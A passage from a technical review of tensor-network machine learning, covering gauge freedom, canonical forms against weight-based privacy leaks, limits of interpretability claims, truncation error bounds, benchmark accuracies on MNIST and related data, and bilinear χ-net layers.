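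Marzouk and colleagues leave tree tensor networks to future work. Their method should also work for trees, since a tree can count the chosen features as it merges branches, but no proof has been published yet. They did not test the explanations with users, and they mention criticism of Shapley values without trying to answer it. Their values are exact for a given background distribution, and a different background gives different values.

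### Gauge freedom

All the quantities so far depend only on the function that the network computes. The entries of a single tensor are different, because many sets of tensors give the same function. On any bond, one can insert an invertible matrix G and its inverse, then multiply G into the tensor on the left and G⁻¹ into the tensor on the right:

A B = (A G)(G⁻¹ B).

Physicists call this gauge freedom. The function x₁ + x₂, for example, is the product of the row vector (x₁, 1) and the column vector (1, x₂)ᵀ. If G has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the two vectors become (x₁, x₁ + 1) and (1 − x₂, x₂)ᵀ. Their product is

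x₁(1 − x₂) + (x₁ + 1)x₂ = x₁ + x₂.

Each of the two terms in the second version includes the product x₁x₂, but these products cancel, so the function has no interaction between the inputs. Someone who inspected a single value of the bond index would find an interaction that exists only in this choice of tensors.

A large part of the weights is arbitrary in this sense. In the 784-pixel chain with a bond dimension of 20, each of the 783 bonds allows any invertible 20 × 20 matrix. These matrices contain 313,200 free numbers, half of the chain's 627,000 parameters.

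A canonical form removes some or all of this freedom by convention. The usual one makes every tensor an isometry except one, called the orthogonality centre, using the same kind of conversion that Murota and Kobori described for trees. When we contract the chain with itself, the isometries cancel, as in MERA, so Z equals the sum of the centre's squared entries. Splitting the centre at a neighbouring bond gives the singular values for that cut, from which we can compute the entropy. Valverde and colleagues note that networks with loops, such as grids, don't in general have an exact orthogonality centre, and people use approximations.

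Even for a chain, this form is not unique. For any value of a bond index, flipping the sign of the corresponding tensor entries on both sides of the bond leaves the result unchanged, so a single bond with 20 values has 2²⁰ (about a million) equivalent choices. If two singular values are equal, one can also rotate the corresponding directions into each other, as in the earlier example of two pixels that always agree.

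### Canonical forms and privacy

Arbitrary choices in the weights can reveal facts about the training data. In *Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks*, Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues (2022) begin by showing this for ordinary neural networks. Suppose a feature that is irrelevant to the prediction equals +1 for every patient in the training data. A neuron with weight w for this feature and bias b then receives the constant w + b. Training pushes this sum towards zero, so w and b tend to end up with opposite signs. If the feature always equals −1, the constant is b − w, and w and b tend to end up with the same sign. Anyone who can see the weights can therefore work out which value the patients had.

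The leak also occurred with real records. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues trained networks to predict the outcome of COVID-19 infections from demographic data and symptoms, and added a useless feature, whether the date of the record was odd or even. They then trained a simple logistic regression on the weights of many such networks to predict whether odd or even dates had been more common in a network's training data, and it succeeded.

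To prevent this in chains, Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues constructed a canonical form that gives each function exactly one set of weights. The weights then depend only on the function, not on how training arrived at it. They prove that an attacker who sees these weights can do no better than one who can only query the model. In chains trained on medical records, they found large reductions in the probability that an attacker could extract information from the weights. *TensorKrowch* (2023), a software library from the same research group, can convert a trained chain to this form.

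A unique form also helps researchers interpret the weights, because they can compare models tensor by tensor. If two chains in this form have different tensors, they compute different functions, which isn't guaranteed in other forms. But the convention that picks the form is mathematical, and it gives no reason to expect a single value of a bond index to correspond to a concept.

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues took the opposite approach and hid the weights by applying random gauge matrices to their chains. They then tried to identify which of six groups of patients a model had been trained on. The table gives the share of correct guesses, where 0.5 is chance. The attacker sees only yes-or-no predictions in the first column, numerical scores in the second, and the model's parameters in the third.

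| Model | Predictions | Scores | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained once | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Logistic regression, averaged over many runs | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Chain made from a logistic regression | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Chain made from a neural network | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

The chains in the table come from models whose outputs had been rounded to two levels, which also partly explains the lower scores in the first two columns. On the largest group of patients, rounding reduced the area under the curve from 0.74 for the regression to 0.68 for its chain.

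The random matrices made the parameters useless to this attacker, and the parameters would be just as useless to a person trying to interpret them one by one. Both can still learn from the function the chain computes. An attacker who knows that the chain imitates a logistic regression can query it, reconstruct the coefficients and attack those instead, which raises the share of correct guesses from 0.51 to 0.75.

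## Do exact calculations and explicit scales make a model understandable?

Tensor networks are usually considered interpretable because a computer can calculate quantities that describe what they have learned. A review, *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), summarises Ran and Su's argument that one can extract entropies and mutual information from these models, and so learn how much information each feature carries and how it depends on its context. In *Tensor networks for interpretable and efficient quantum-inspired machine learning*, Ran and Su define interpretability as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. By that definition, someone still has to show that a person can use these quantities to understand why a model made a decision.

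Ran and Su count Bayesian networks and Boltzmann machines among existing "white-box" models. In a typical Bayesian network, people name the variables first ("smoker", "cough"), and the model then learns how they depend on each other. The hidden units of a Boltzmann machine and the internal indices of a tensor network have no names. All of these models have a clear mathematical theory, but a person can tell what a model is about only from named variables. There is little evidence on what people learn from tensor networks. A survey, *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* (2023), calls their interpretability largely underexplored, and Valverde and colleagues find little validation on complex real-world models.

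### Concepts, causes and mechanisms

A single value of an internal index need not correspond to a concept, because gauge freedom allows the values to be mixed without changing the function. A defender can reply that we should look at which inputs the model treats as equal. If we cut a chain in the middle, every left half of an input produces a vector on the cut bond. When two left halves produce the same vector, the model gives the same output for both, whatever right half follows. A change of gauge multiplies both vectors by the same invertible matrix, so they stay equal.

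In a chain that computes the remainder after division by 7, the left halves of the inputs can fall into seven groups, one for each remainder, and a person could name them. This only works if there are few groups. A chain trained on photographs can give every left half its own vector, and someone has to find meaningful directions in a space of perhaps 20 dimensions. Researchers face the same problem with the activations of an ordinary neural network.

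Entropy and mutual information measure dependence, not causation. Suppose two input bits always agree in the data, and a classifier outputs the first. If both values are equally common, the second bit has mutual information of ln 2 with the output, the maximum for a bit, but changing it alone never changes the output. Recomputing the output after changing one input and holding the others fixed shows what causes the model's output, though not what causes the outcome in the world. This test works for any neural network, so the tensor network has no advantage here.

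Marzouk and colleagues compute exact Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs but don't show how the model computes it. For example, two models might each take 21 bits, with fair coin flips as the background. The first outputs 1 if most of the bits are 1, and the second outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd. When all the bits are 1, both models output 1. Both also have an average output of 1/2 and treat all bits alike, so every bit has a Shapley value of 1/42 in both models. Yet flipping a single bit changes only the second model's output.

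Shapley values for combinations of features can reveal more. *Tensor Networks Meet Neural Networks* describes a method by Heidari and Rabusseau that builds a tensor network to imitate a black-box model and computes these values from it. The standard version for pairs measures how much more two features contribute together than separately, averaged over the sets of other features that are already fixed. For any pair of bits in the example, this is about +0.025 for parity and −0.004 for majority, so it distinguishes the two models. But an image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and someone would have to infer the algorithm from their values. Shapley values for combinations of any size also depend only on the function a model computes, so a chain and a tree that both compute parity have identical values, although they combine the bits in different ways.

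### A hierarchy that someone chose

The designer of a tree chooses which inputs merge first, and that order may not suit the task. But the order is known and the whole computation follows it, whereas researchers have to guess the relevant scales in an ordinary network. The designer can also use the data to choose the order, as Alexander and colleagues did.

A model with explicit scales and exact calculations can still be hard to understand. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, give an example from physics, the two-dimensional Ising model of a magnet. Physicists can remove some of its spins by simple decimation and describe the rest exactly, but the new description links spins that are far apart and is harder to use than the original. Cutting those links by hand makes the description local again, but its predictions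 are then no longer exact.

A layered model doesn't necessarily find the right large-scale variables. Mehta and Schwab argued in 2014 that restricted Boltzmann machines perform a kind of renormalization. But Greenspan and colleagues recount that later work suggested these machines, without further assumptions, do not always find the large-scale features physicists look for.

### When the truncation error is an average

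Every coarse-graining step can discard information, and the effect that information could have had depends on how the algorithm measures error. The covariance algorithm in *Learning Relevant Features of Data with Multi-scale Tensor Networks* measures error as a fraction of the average squared length of the training vectors.

Suppose that all feature vectors have length one, and that a pattern occurs at one merge in 1 of 10,000 training examples, in a direction of its own. That direction then has an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁴. In the more accurate of the two MNIST trees that Stoudenmire built from images alone, the discarded eigenvalues at a merge could total up to 6 × 10⁻⁴, so the algorithm would drop this direction unless even rarer ones had already used up that total. The algorithm ignores the labels, so it would treat the pattern the same way whether it was a speck of dirt or a detail that determines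 the correct output.

Ordinary testing can easily miss the loss of the pattern, because a test set of 10,000 examples contains it once on average and has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. Mixing a linear classifier into the covariance matrix, as Stoudenmire also did, preserves the pattern only if the classifier uses it. A linear classifier adds up the separate effects of the pixels, so it can miss a pattern that matters only as a combination.

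Splitting up the data may help. *Fruit of Preterition*, a blog post about ordinary networks, suggests that averaging over all inputs can blur circuits that work only in certain contexts, and proposes grouping the inputs and analysing each group separately. For the tree, suppose the rare pattern occurs in a tenth of the examples from a context that makes up a thousandth of the data. A covariance matrix for that context alone gives the pattern an eigenvalue of 0.1, far above the cutoff, but someone has to find the context first.

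The cutoff limits the average loss from each merge separately, so the total loss can be much larger. Merging 784 pixels into two indices takes 782 isometries, whose losses could add up to 782 × 0.0006, or about 47 per cent of the average squared length. The real total is probably much smaller, since many merges involve pixels that are nearly always white, but the cutoff doesn't guarantee this.

A user can still check how much of an individual input a tree keeps. An isometry preserves the length of the part it keeps, so if the original feature vector has length one, the squared length of the coarse-grained vector is exactly the share that survived. For an input with the rare pattern, this share is zero. A user could flag inputs that lose much more than usual, but couldn't tell from the share alone whether the lost detail was important.

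### When the limit covers every input

One can also truncate the weights themselves, for example by shortening the bonds of a trained chain with singular value decompositions. Let W̃ be the simplified weight tensor and f̃ the model that uses it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

|f(x) − f̃(x)| = |(W − W̃) · Φ(x)| ≤ ‖W − W̃‖ ‖Φ(x)‖,

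where ‖ ‖ stands for length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If all feature vectors have length one, the output changes by at most δ = ‖W − W̃‖. This holds for every input, including rare ones and ones that an attacker has designed.

Valverde and colleagues explain that the error from compressing a tensor into a chain depends on the squares of the discarded singular values. The decomposition produces these values, and the sum of their squares over all bonds is an upper limit on δ². This limit can also certify single predictions, because a truncation that changes each class's output by at most δ can't change the predicted class of an input whose leading class is more than 2δ ahead.

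A model with 20 black-and-white pixels shows how this differs from an average. Its output is +1 for every picture except one, which gets −1. With one-hot features, each picture selects one entry of W. Cutting between pixels 10 and 11 turns W into a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with two nonzero singular values, about 1,024 and 2. Dropping the smaller one removes only 4 millionths of the squared length of W, but it changes the output for the exceptional picture from −1 to almost +1. With δ about 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz limit allows for the actual error of 1.996, and requiring δ < 1 would have kept the second singular value.

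For large inputs, that requirement becomes impractical. If a model takes 784 black-and-white pixels and outputs +1 or −1 for every possible image, its W has length 2³⁹², or about 10¹¹⁸. Keeping δ below 1 means removing less than one part in 10¹¹⁸ of that length, but standard computer arithmetic is precise to only about 16 digits. Truncating a millionth of the length would guarantee only that the error stays below 10¹¹², while the correct outputs are +1 or −1.

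The limit is so loose because the length of W counts all possible images equally, and almost all of them look like noise. The limit is tighter for a model whose outputs on such images are close to zero. The actual error is also usually far below the limit, which is reached only when Φ(x) points in the same direction as W − W̃ or the opposite one. With the feature map (1, x), the limit is even looser because the feature vectors no longer have length one. An image with 100 black pixels on a white background has a feature vector of length 2⁵⁰, so the limit on its error is about 10¹⁵ times δ.

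### Scale-aware interpretability

Greenspan and colleagues want guarantees of this sort for ordinary neural networks. Their agenda, scale-aware interpretability, is a proposal with a survey of earlier work and contains no new experiments. They want a method to find the natural scales at which a network organises information, determine which features are relevant at each scale, and guarantee, or at least diagnose, when finer details can be ignored.

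Implicit renormalization is the coarse-graining a network does itself during training and use, as distinct from what an analyst does to it. A clear example is the diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. When there is a lot of noise, only the overall composition is visible, and the network adds edges and textures as the noise level falls. Language models also seem to track slowly changing features, such as the topic or the speaker, alongside the grammar of individual words.

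In explicit renormalization, an analyst constructs a coarser description afterwards. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. A shorter list may have a single feature for scientists in general, while a longer one may have separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. They argue that the analyst's scales should match the network's own, or the coarse description may be hard to understand. In a tree tensor network, these scales match by construction because the layers an analyst inspects are the steps of the computation.

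Greenspan and colleagues seek a guarantee called separation of scales. In its strict form, no change confined to the ignored details, even a rare and catastrophic one, can move a chosen observable by more than ε. The Cauchy–Schwarz limit is a similar statement about truncated weights, with the model's output as the observable and δ as ε. But Greenspan and colleagues expect rigorous versions only in toy models and under restricted conditions. They consider a probabilistic statement about how details at different scales vary together reasonably achievable. Like the covariance cutoff, such a statement can allow rare exceptions.

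They recognize this danger and list "dangerously irrelevant" features among the ways a method can fail. In physics, the term describes something that shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect at large scales. The pattern in 1 of 10,000 examples is similar, since its average weight is tiny but it completely determines the correct output. The other failures they list are choosing the wrong scale, setting a cutoff at the wrong resolution, and using a notion of relevance that doesn't fit the level of detail the computation needs.

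*Fruit of Preterition* proposes testing whether scales separate by turning the similarities between a network's responses into a random walk and looking for a gap between its large and small eigenvalues. Without a gap, there is no natural cutoff. The post presents no experiments, but the same question applies to Stoudenmire's MNIST tree. If there were a clear gap, lowering the cutoff from 10⁻³ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ should have added few directions. Instead, both top indices roughly tripled in size and the test errors fell by a quarter. Some of this growth may come from the lower layers, which also kept more directions. Still, the tree has explicit scales but no obvious point where the remaining details stop mattering.

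Greenspan and colleagues do not mention tensor networks or MERA, even though both have roots in renormalization. Much of the work they survey removes detail along a continuous scale, but they also allow for real-space methods, which remove or group neighbouring sites step by step, as a tree does. One method they describe, real-space mutual information, compresses a region into a few variables that carry as much information as possible about distant surroundings, with a buffer zone in between. Like the matrix of Bradley and colleagues, it selects variables by their relation to the rest of the system. The buffer filters out short-range correlations, which MERA's disentanglers are also meant to remove. The demonstrations the paper cites are on physical systems.

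### Who decides what matters?

An earlier blog post from the same group, *Renormalization Redux*, drew objections that also apply to tensor networks. A field theorist complained that the post had not named or justified a regulator, the rule by which physicists remove contributions beyond some limit. In reply, the group compared networks to lattices, where a rule for grouping sites serves as the regulator and physicists have a lot of freedom in choosing it. They agreed that finding natural scales in real networks was an open problem. The rule is explicit in a tree, though not necessarily right for the task. The pixels set the finest scale, the isometries do the grouping, and the cutoff determines how much detail survives.

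Another commenter argued that there is no principled way to decide from inside a network which details are noise. Even the network's predictions are an unreliable guide, because if a language model goes off on a tangent and then returns to the subject, the tangent changes many predicted words but may not matter to anyone. People want to know how the model affects the world. The 2026 paper partly addresses this objection by having the analyst specify the observable and the acceptable error. Someone using a tensor network also has to decide which outputs and errors matter before an exact calculation can help.

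The group was also asked how its approach would describe a tiger, given chemical measurements from every point in its body. Averages might describe the animal's overall thermodynamics but miss its cells and organs, and a trained network may have equally specialised parts. The group answered with the example of semiconductors, where physicists can treat the regular crystal as a background, include the nearest impurities one by one, and average over distant ones. The group hoped to describe a network's behaviour in the same way, as a few specific circuits on top of an averaged background. In a tree, this would mean keeping certain rare directions however small their eigenvalues are, so someone would have to know which ones to keep.

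## How accurate are chain, tree and MERA models?

On small greyscale images, the best chains come within a few percentage points of deep convolutional networks, and trees score slightly lower. Few researchers have benchmarked MERA. On colour photographs, published results for plain chains and trees are poor.

### Digits and clothing

*TensorNetwork for Machine Learning* (2019) was for years the usual reference for chains. It reported 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST and 88 per cent on Fashion-MNIST with little tuning. In *Deep tensor networks with matrix product operators*, Žunkovič (2022) searched systematically for good training settings and augmented the data with shifted, blurred and distorted copies of the images. A plain chain trained this way made about 30 per cent fewer errors on Fashion-MNIST.

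Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2020) trained grids of tensors (PEPS) both directly on pixels and on top of a convolutional layer in *Supervised Learning with Projected Entangled Pair States*. The figures for low-rank trees, whose tensors are further restricted to reduce the number of parameters, come from *Survey on Computational Applications of Tensor Network Simulations* (2024). Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a separate chain for each class in *Geometric Prototype Learning in Quantum Hilbert Space with Matrix Product States*. Hsing and Tu (2026) provide a simple convolutional baseline in *Tensor-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks*.

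The parameter counts for tensor networks in the table follow from the layouts that the papers describe.

| Model | Year | Size and preprocessing | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, Stoudenmire and Schwab | 2016 | m = 120, up to 5.6 million parameters; 14 × 14 pixels | 99.03% | – |
| Chain, *TensorNetwork for Machine Learning* | 2019 | little tuning | 98% | 88% |
| Chain, Žunkovič | 2022 | m = 60, about 5.6 million parameters; augmented | 99.50% | 91.55% |
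| Ten such chains, averaged | 2022 | as above | 99.63% | 92.43% |
| One chain per class, Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | – | – | 84.79% |
| Tree, Stoudenmire | 2018 | for Fashion-MNIST, four tree layers under a chain | 98.11% | 88.97% |
| Low-rank tree | 2024 | m = 8 for MNIST, 16 for Fashion-MNIST | 98.3% | 90.3% |
| Ten small trees, Murota and Kobori | 2025 | m = 2, 20,600 parameters; 16 × 16 pixels | 96.65% | – |
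| MERA, Kong and colleagues | 2021 | m not reported | 90.3% | – |
| Grid, Cheng and colleagues | 2020 | m = 5 for MNIST, about 1.6 million parameters; pixels in 2 × 2 blocks | 97.02% | 88.3% |
| Convolutional layer under a grid | 2020 | m = 5 | 99.31% | 91.2% |
| Fully connected network | 2020 | 1,000 hidden units, 795,000 parameters | – | 88.3% |
| Convolutional layer under a fully connected network | 2020 | 1,000 hidden units | – | 91.0% |
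| LeNet-5 (convolutional) | 1998 | – | 99% | – |
| One convolutional layer, Hsing and Tu | 2026 | 256 filters, 128 hidden units | – | 92.5% |
| GoogLeNet (deep convolutional) | – | no augmentation | – | 93.7% |

Neither of the two newer tensor networks in the table beats the results from before 2025. The gap to neural networks is also larger than it looks, because Žunkovič's chains were trained on augmented data, while GoogLeNet and the network with one convolutional layer were not. However, Hsing and Tu, like Cheng and colleagues, report the best test accuracy reached at any point in training, which slightly overstates a model's accuracy.

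Cheng and colleagues conclude that grids are clearly better than chains and match fully connected networks with far fewer parameters. Grids do beat chains at equal bond dimension, but a chain with m = 120 made about a third as many errors on MNIST as their best grid. The claim about fully connected networks holds at m = 3, where the grid has about 220,000 parameters, 28 per cent of the network's total. At m = 5, where the grid reached its best MNIST score, it has twice as many parameters as the network. On Fashion-MNIST, the two were almost equally accurate when placed on top of the same convolutional layer, so that layer probably accounts for most of their accuracy.

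One much-quoted chain result, 92.2 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, doesn't belong in the table. The *Survey on Computational Applications of Tensor Network Simulations* notes that it comes from the area under a curve, which can overstate accuracy.

### Colour photographs

Murota and Kobori also tried the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They shrank each image from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and used ten trees with m = 8, about 323,000 parameters in all. They report 90.31 per cent accuracy in training but only 45.41 per cent in testing. They wanted good starting values for quantum circuits and did not try to prevent overfitting, so a better-trained forest would probably do better. Still, the test result is far below the roughly 88 per cent that Hallam and colleagues reached with tensor networks on top of convolutional layers.

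Hsing and Tu also built a hybrid network. An ordinary 3 × 3 filter has nine weights, one per pixel. They replaced it with a full tensor of 2⁹ = 512 weights, one for every product of the nine pixels' features, and slid it over the image like a filter. With one such layer, the network reached 93.1 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 92.5 per cent for ordinary filters, and with two layers it reached 93.7 per cent. The whole model is not a tensor network, because it has nonlinear functions between its layers. But the result suggests that multiplication does not limit the accuracy of tensor networks, at least when small tensors act on small patches.

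### A radar-image classifier

Applied papers often use tensor networks where a small or inspectable model would be useful. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026) trained a tree to recognise eight types of military vehicle in radar images of 32 × 32 pixels. It classified 99.05 per cent of 2,840 test images correctly, making about 27 mistakes. They did not train a neural network for comparison. They also split the images into training and test sets at random, so the result gives little evidence of how well the tree would work on new terrain or viewing angles.

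They then poisoned the data to test whether the tree would learn a false clue. In one experiment, they made the brightness of a single background pixel depend on the vehicle type. In another, they added a different faint noise pattern to the whole background for each type.

| Training data | Accuracy on poisoned test images | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 99.05% |
| One poisoned pixel | 99.3% | 92.68% |
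| Poisoned background | 99.86% | 82.18% |

The tree learned both false clues, so it wasn't robust in the usual sense. But Scharf and colleagues detected the problem from the weights alone by computing the entropy between each pixel and the rest of the model. The single poisoned pixel had by far the highest entropy, and in the second experiment the background stood out. An analyst can use a map of these entropies without clean data, but has to know where the vehicle should be.

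Truncating the trained tree to 75 per cent of its original size did not reduce its accuracy, and at 47 per cent it still classified 97.11 per cent of the images correctly. These savings are modest, and without a comparison with a compressed neural network, they don't show that a tree is the better choice for a drone or an aircraft.

### Heartbeats, sequences and text

Chains seem better suited to signals, which already have an order. Zhang and colleagues used chains on electrocardiograms, mainly to find where in the heart a premature beat started. Each chain learns to give high probability to the signals of one class, and a new signal goes to the class whose chain fits it best.

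On a five-class task, the chains reached 91.72 per cent accuracy, compared with 88.97 per cent for a convolutional network, 86.44 per cent for an LSTM (a recurrent network) and 83.33 per cent for a nearest-neighbour method. When Zhang and colleagues split the task into a series of simpler decisions, the chains rose to 93.33 per cent and the convolutional network to 89.20 per cent. This is one of the few cases where a tensor network beats standard neural networks on real data. But on the five-class task, the chains' lead over the convolutional network is only about as large as the standard deviation of either model's accuracy. The test sets also seem to be small, because every reported accuracy on one of the two-class tasks is a multiple of 1/160.

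A stricter test uses sequences that follow a known rule. Žunkovič trained chain-shaped models to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbours. To predict one, two, three and four steps ahead, a model with a single layer needed bond dimensions of 2, 4, 8 and 18. When the model had one layer per step, bond dimensions of 2, 2 and 3 were enough to predict one, two and three steps ahead, but these deeper models were harder to train, and Žunkovič found no four-layer solution. Some models trained on rows of 5 cells also worked on rows of up to 100.

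A chain that models language needs a separate matrix for every word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and m = 1,000, the matrices contain 50 billion numbers, even if all positions share them. Everything the model retains from the preceding text still has to fit into a vector of 1,000 numbers. Researchers have proposed tensor-network language models since 2017, but Valverde and colleagues think the comparisons with current language models are insufficient to judge whether these models can compete.

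In language, tensor networks have had clearer success at compressing parts of ordinary networks. A tensor train can replace an embedding layer, the table that stores a vector for every word. Valverde and colleagues cite a film-review classifier whose embedding layer shrank by a factor of 441 while accuracy rose by 1 per cent. In an English-to-German translation model, compressing the layer by a factor of 15 lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.3 points.

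Chains that generate data have also historically lagged behind neural networks, partly because correlations in a chain fade exponentially with distance, according to the review *When AI meets quantum information* (2026). *Efficient Probabilistic Tensor Networks* (Hameed and Rabusseau, 2025) reports that PixelCNN, a neural network that generates an image pixel by pixel, still does better than a chain on MNIST.

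### Limits that come from the design

Doubling the bond dimension m makes a chain about four times as large and a tree about eight times as large. For a grid, the approximate method of Cheng and colleagues then needs 64 times as much computation. Exact contraction of a grid is #P-hard, and exact contraction of a large two-dimensional MERA is also impractical. Faster chips can raise these limits only a little. *Cost scaling of MPS and TTNS simulations for 2D and 3D systems* (2026) argues that in physics there should be a system size beyond which grids and MERA need less computation than chains, whose bond dimensions must keep growing. Nobody has shown such a crossover for image classifiers.

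A second limit is that a chain or tree normally has separate tensors for every position. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a chain with m = 100 would need about 3 billion parameters. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, so the number of filter weights doesn't depend on image size, and the network can recognise a pattern anywhere in the image after learning it in one corner.

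Without this sharing, tensor networks can fit the training images and still fail on new ones. *Entanglement and Tensor Networks for Supervised Image Classification* (2020) tested a very simple model that divides the image into small blocks with no bonds between them. Even blocks of 2 × 2 pixels gave nearly 100 per cent training accuracy on MNIST, but test accuracy was clearly lower. Cheng and colleagues' grid reached 99.68 per cent in training with m = 2. These models have enough capacity to fit the training data but lack a built-in preference for local patterns that can occur anywhere in the image.

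Sharing one tensor along a chain doesn't solve the problem, because neighbours in the chain are not always neighbours in the image. When Žunkovič used the same tensor at every site, the error on Fashion-MNIST rose from 8.45 to 11.23 per cent.

The evidence that flattening the image into a line causes the whole gap is weaker, although flattening is often blamed for it. Žunkovič put the pixels in a fixed random order, which destroys horizontal and vertical neighbourhoods. The error of the ordinary chain rose only from 0.50 to 0.73 per cent on MNIST and from 8.45 to 9.00 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. The augmented images may have made up for some of the lost structure, since they include examples of changes that leave the label the same. Grids avoid flattening, but without a convolutional layer they scored only 0.3 points more on Fashion-MNIST than the 2019 chain.

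### Problems that better engineering can solve

Training often fails to find the best function a chain can represent. Žunkovič's chains stopped improving at a bond dimension m of about 70 on MNIST and 100 on Fashion-MNIST, and some larger ones did worse. But averaging ten chains with m = 60 gives the same function as a single chain with m = 600, whose matrices contain the smaller ones as blocks along the diagonal. That chain has an error rate of 0.37 per cent on MNIST and 7.57 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, so direct training missed better solutions.

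Multiplying many matrices also causes numerical problems. If the matrices start with random entries of variance 1 and m = 20, each site multiplies the typical size of the product by √20, or about 4.5. After about 60 sites, the product exceeds the largest number in standard 32-bit arithmetic. Hameed and Rabusseau found that ordinary gradient descent on a chain of 100 tensors failed after two steps. They essentially solved this problem by dividing the running product by its own size at every site and adding up the logarithms of these sizes separately. Training then works on sequences ten times longer, and on MNIST it is ten times faster than the sweeping algorithm from physics.

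The usual feature maps also prevent the model from multiplying an input by itself. Nie (2025), in *Deep Tree Tensor Networks*, considers this one of the two main reasons why tensor networks have been limited to simple tasks, the other being low computational efficiency. With the map (1, x), the output changes linearly with each pixel's brightness when the other pixels are fixed, so the model can't respond most strongly to a medium grey. The map with a cosine and a sine allows only a single arc.

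Adding powers of x to the feature map removes the restriction. With (1, x, x²), a chain becomes only one and a half times as large. Nie proves that with enough powers, a tensor network can represent the same functions as a deep polynomial network, though it may need a large bond dimension. The argument is algebraic, so we can't infer from it how many errors the restriction causes. The restriction has no effect on pixels that are purely black or white, because x² = x for them, and most MNIST pixels are close to black or white.

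Defenders' main explanation is hardware and software. Graphics processors are built for large matrix multiplications, while tensor networks often need many small contractions, so a model with fewer operations on paper may not run faster. Finding the best contraction order is NP-hard, although good approximate methods exist. Google's TensorNetwork library, which was meant to bring these methods to machine learning, is now obsolete. Some groups are turning to programmable chips, as in *Towards Tensor Network Models for Low-Latency Jet Tagging on FPGAs* (2026).

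Valverde and colleagues argue that the gap comes from the field's priorities, not from a fundamental theoretical limitation. The physicists and mathematicians who led the field often cared more about formal understanding than about usable software and real applications. The paper compares tensor networks today to neural networks before graphics processors and backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients.

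Žunkovič's results support them in part, because tuning and augmentation closed more than half of the gap between the 2019 chain and GoogLeNet on Fashion-MNIST. But LeNet-5 reached 99 per cent on MNIST in 1998 without modern graphics processors, so poor hardware can't explain why it was still hard to match that accuracy with tensor networks two decades later, with far more computing power. Better tools would help chains and trees, but they would not make large grids or MERA classifiers easy to contract exactly, or give a chain the shared local filters that work well on images.

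## Can a deep network be built so that it unfolds into a tree?

A deep network applies many layers in a row, usually with a nonlinear function between them that prevents their weights from being merged. Multiplication can replace that function. If every layer only multiplies and adds, the layers form a tensor network and the whole network computes a polynomial of its input. This is because composing polynomials gives another polynomial, as *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) points out. Some of these networks train like ordinary deep networks, and one is far more accurate on colour photographs than plain chains and trees. However, they unfold into different trees from the spatial ones in the earlier sections.

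### Bilinear layers as tensors

A bilinear layer applies two matrices, A and B, to the same input x and multiplies the results entry by entry:

yₖ = (Ax)ₖ (Bx)ₖ = Σᵢⱼ Tₖᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ, where Tₖᵢⱼ = Aₖᵢ Bₖⱼ.

Each output of a bilinear layer is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and the three-index tensor T holds all the weights. The weights for a single output k form a square table called an interaction matrix. Each diagonal entry is the weight on an input multiplied by itself, and every other entry is the weight on a product of two different inputs. Many versions of the layer add a third matrix that mixes the outputs. An ordinary layer with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has no such table. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses only three substantial works on interpretability, one of which is about bilinear layers.

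A raw interaction matrix can show interactions that the function doesn't have. For example, the output (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) has an interaction matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), which suggests that the two inputs interact. But the two off-diagonal entries multiply the same product, x₁x₂, and cancel, so the function is x₁² − x₂². Averaging each entry with its mirror image across the diagonal gives a symmetric matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), which correctly shows no interaction. Two single bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetric matrices are equal.

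### Copying the input

In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) stacked such layers into what they call a χ-net. A matrix first maps the input to a hidden vector. Each layer then feeds two copies of its input to a bilinear map, and a final matrix turns the last layer's output into class scores.

Copying is the only nonlinear step. If the two copies were separate vectors, the layer would be linear in each, like any tensor in a tree. Unfolding the network starts at the top and replaces each copying step with two complete versions of everything below it. One layer becomes a tensor with two branches, and L layers become a tree with 2^L leaves. Tensors at the same height are identical because they are copies of one layer.

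Suppose the input is (1, x₁, x₂), the first layer computes h = (1, x₁x₂), and the second layer multiplies h₂ by h₁ + h₂. The output is x₁x₂ + x₁²x₂², a polynomial of degree 4. The constant 1 in the input makes the lower-degree term possible. Without it, every term would have degree exactly 2^L, which would fit most real problems poorly.

The main χ-net in the paper has three layers with 256 hidden values and classifies 32 × 32-pixel greyscale images. Its tree has eight leaves, and the full weight tensor has about 10²⁵ entries, but the network stores only roughly 660,000 numbers. Running it takes only a few matrix multiplications, because a computer can evaluate each layer once and copy the result.

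### Degrees instead of regions

In the trees of Stoudenmire and of Liu and colleagues, each leaf holds one pixel and each branch covers part of the image, whereas every leaf of a χ-net receives the whole image. Moving up a layer in a χ-net doubles the maximum degree of an interaction (the number of pixel values multiplied together in one term) but doesn't join neighbouring regions, so the layers don't correspond to length scales in the image.

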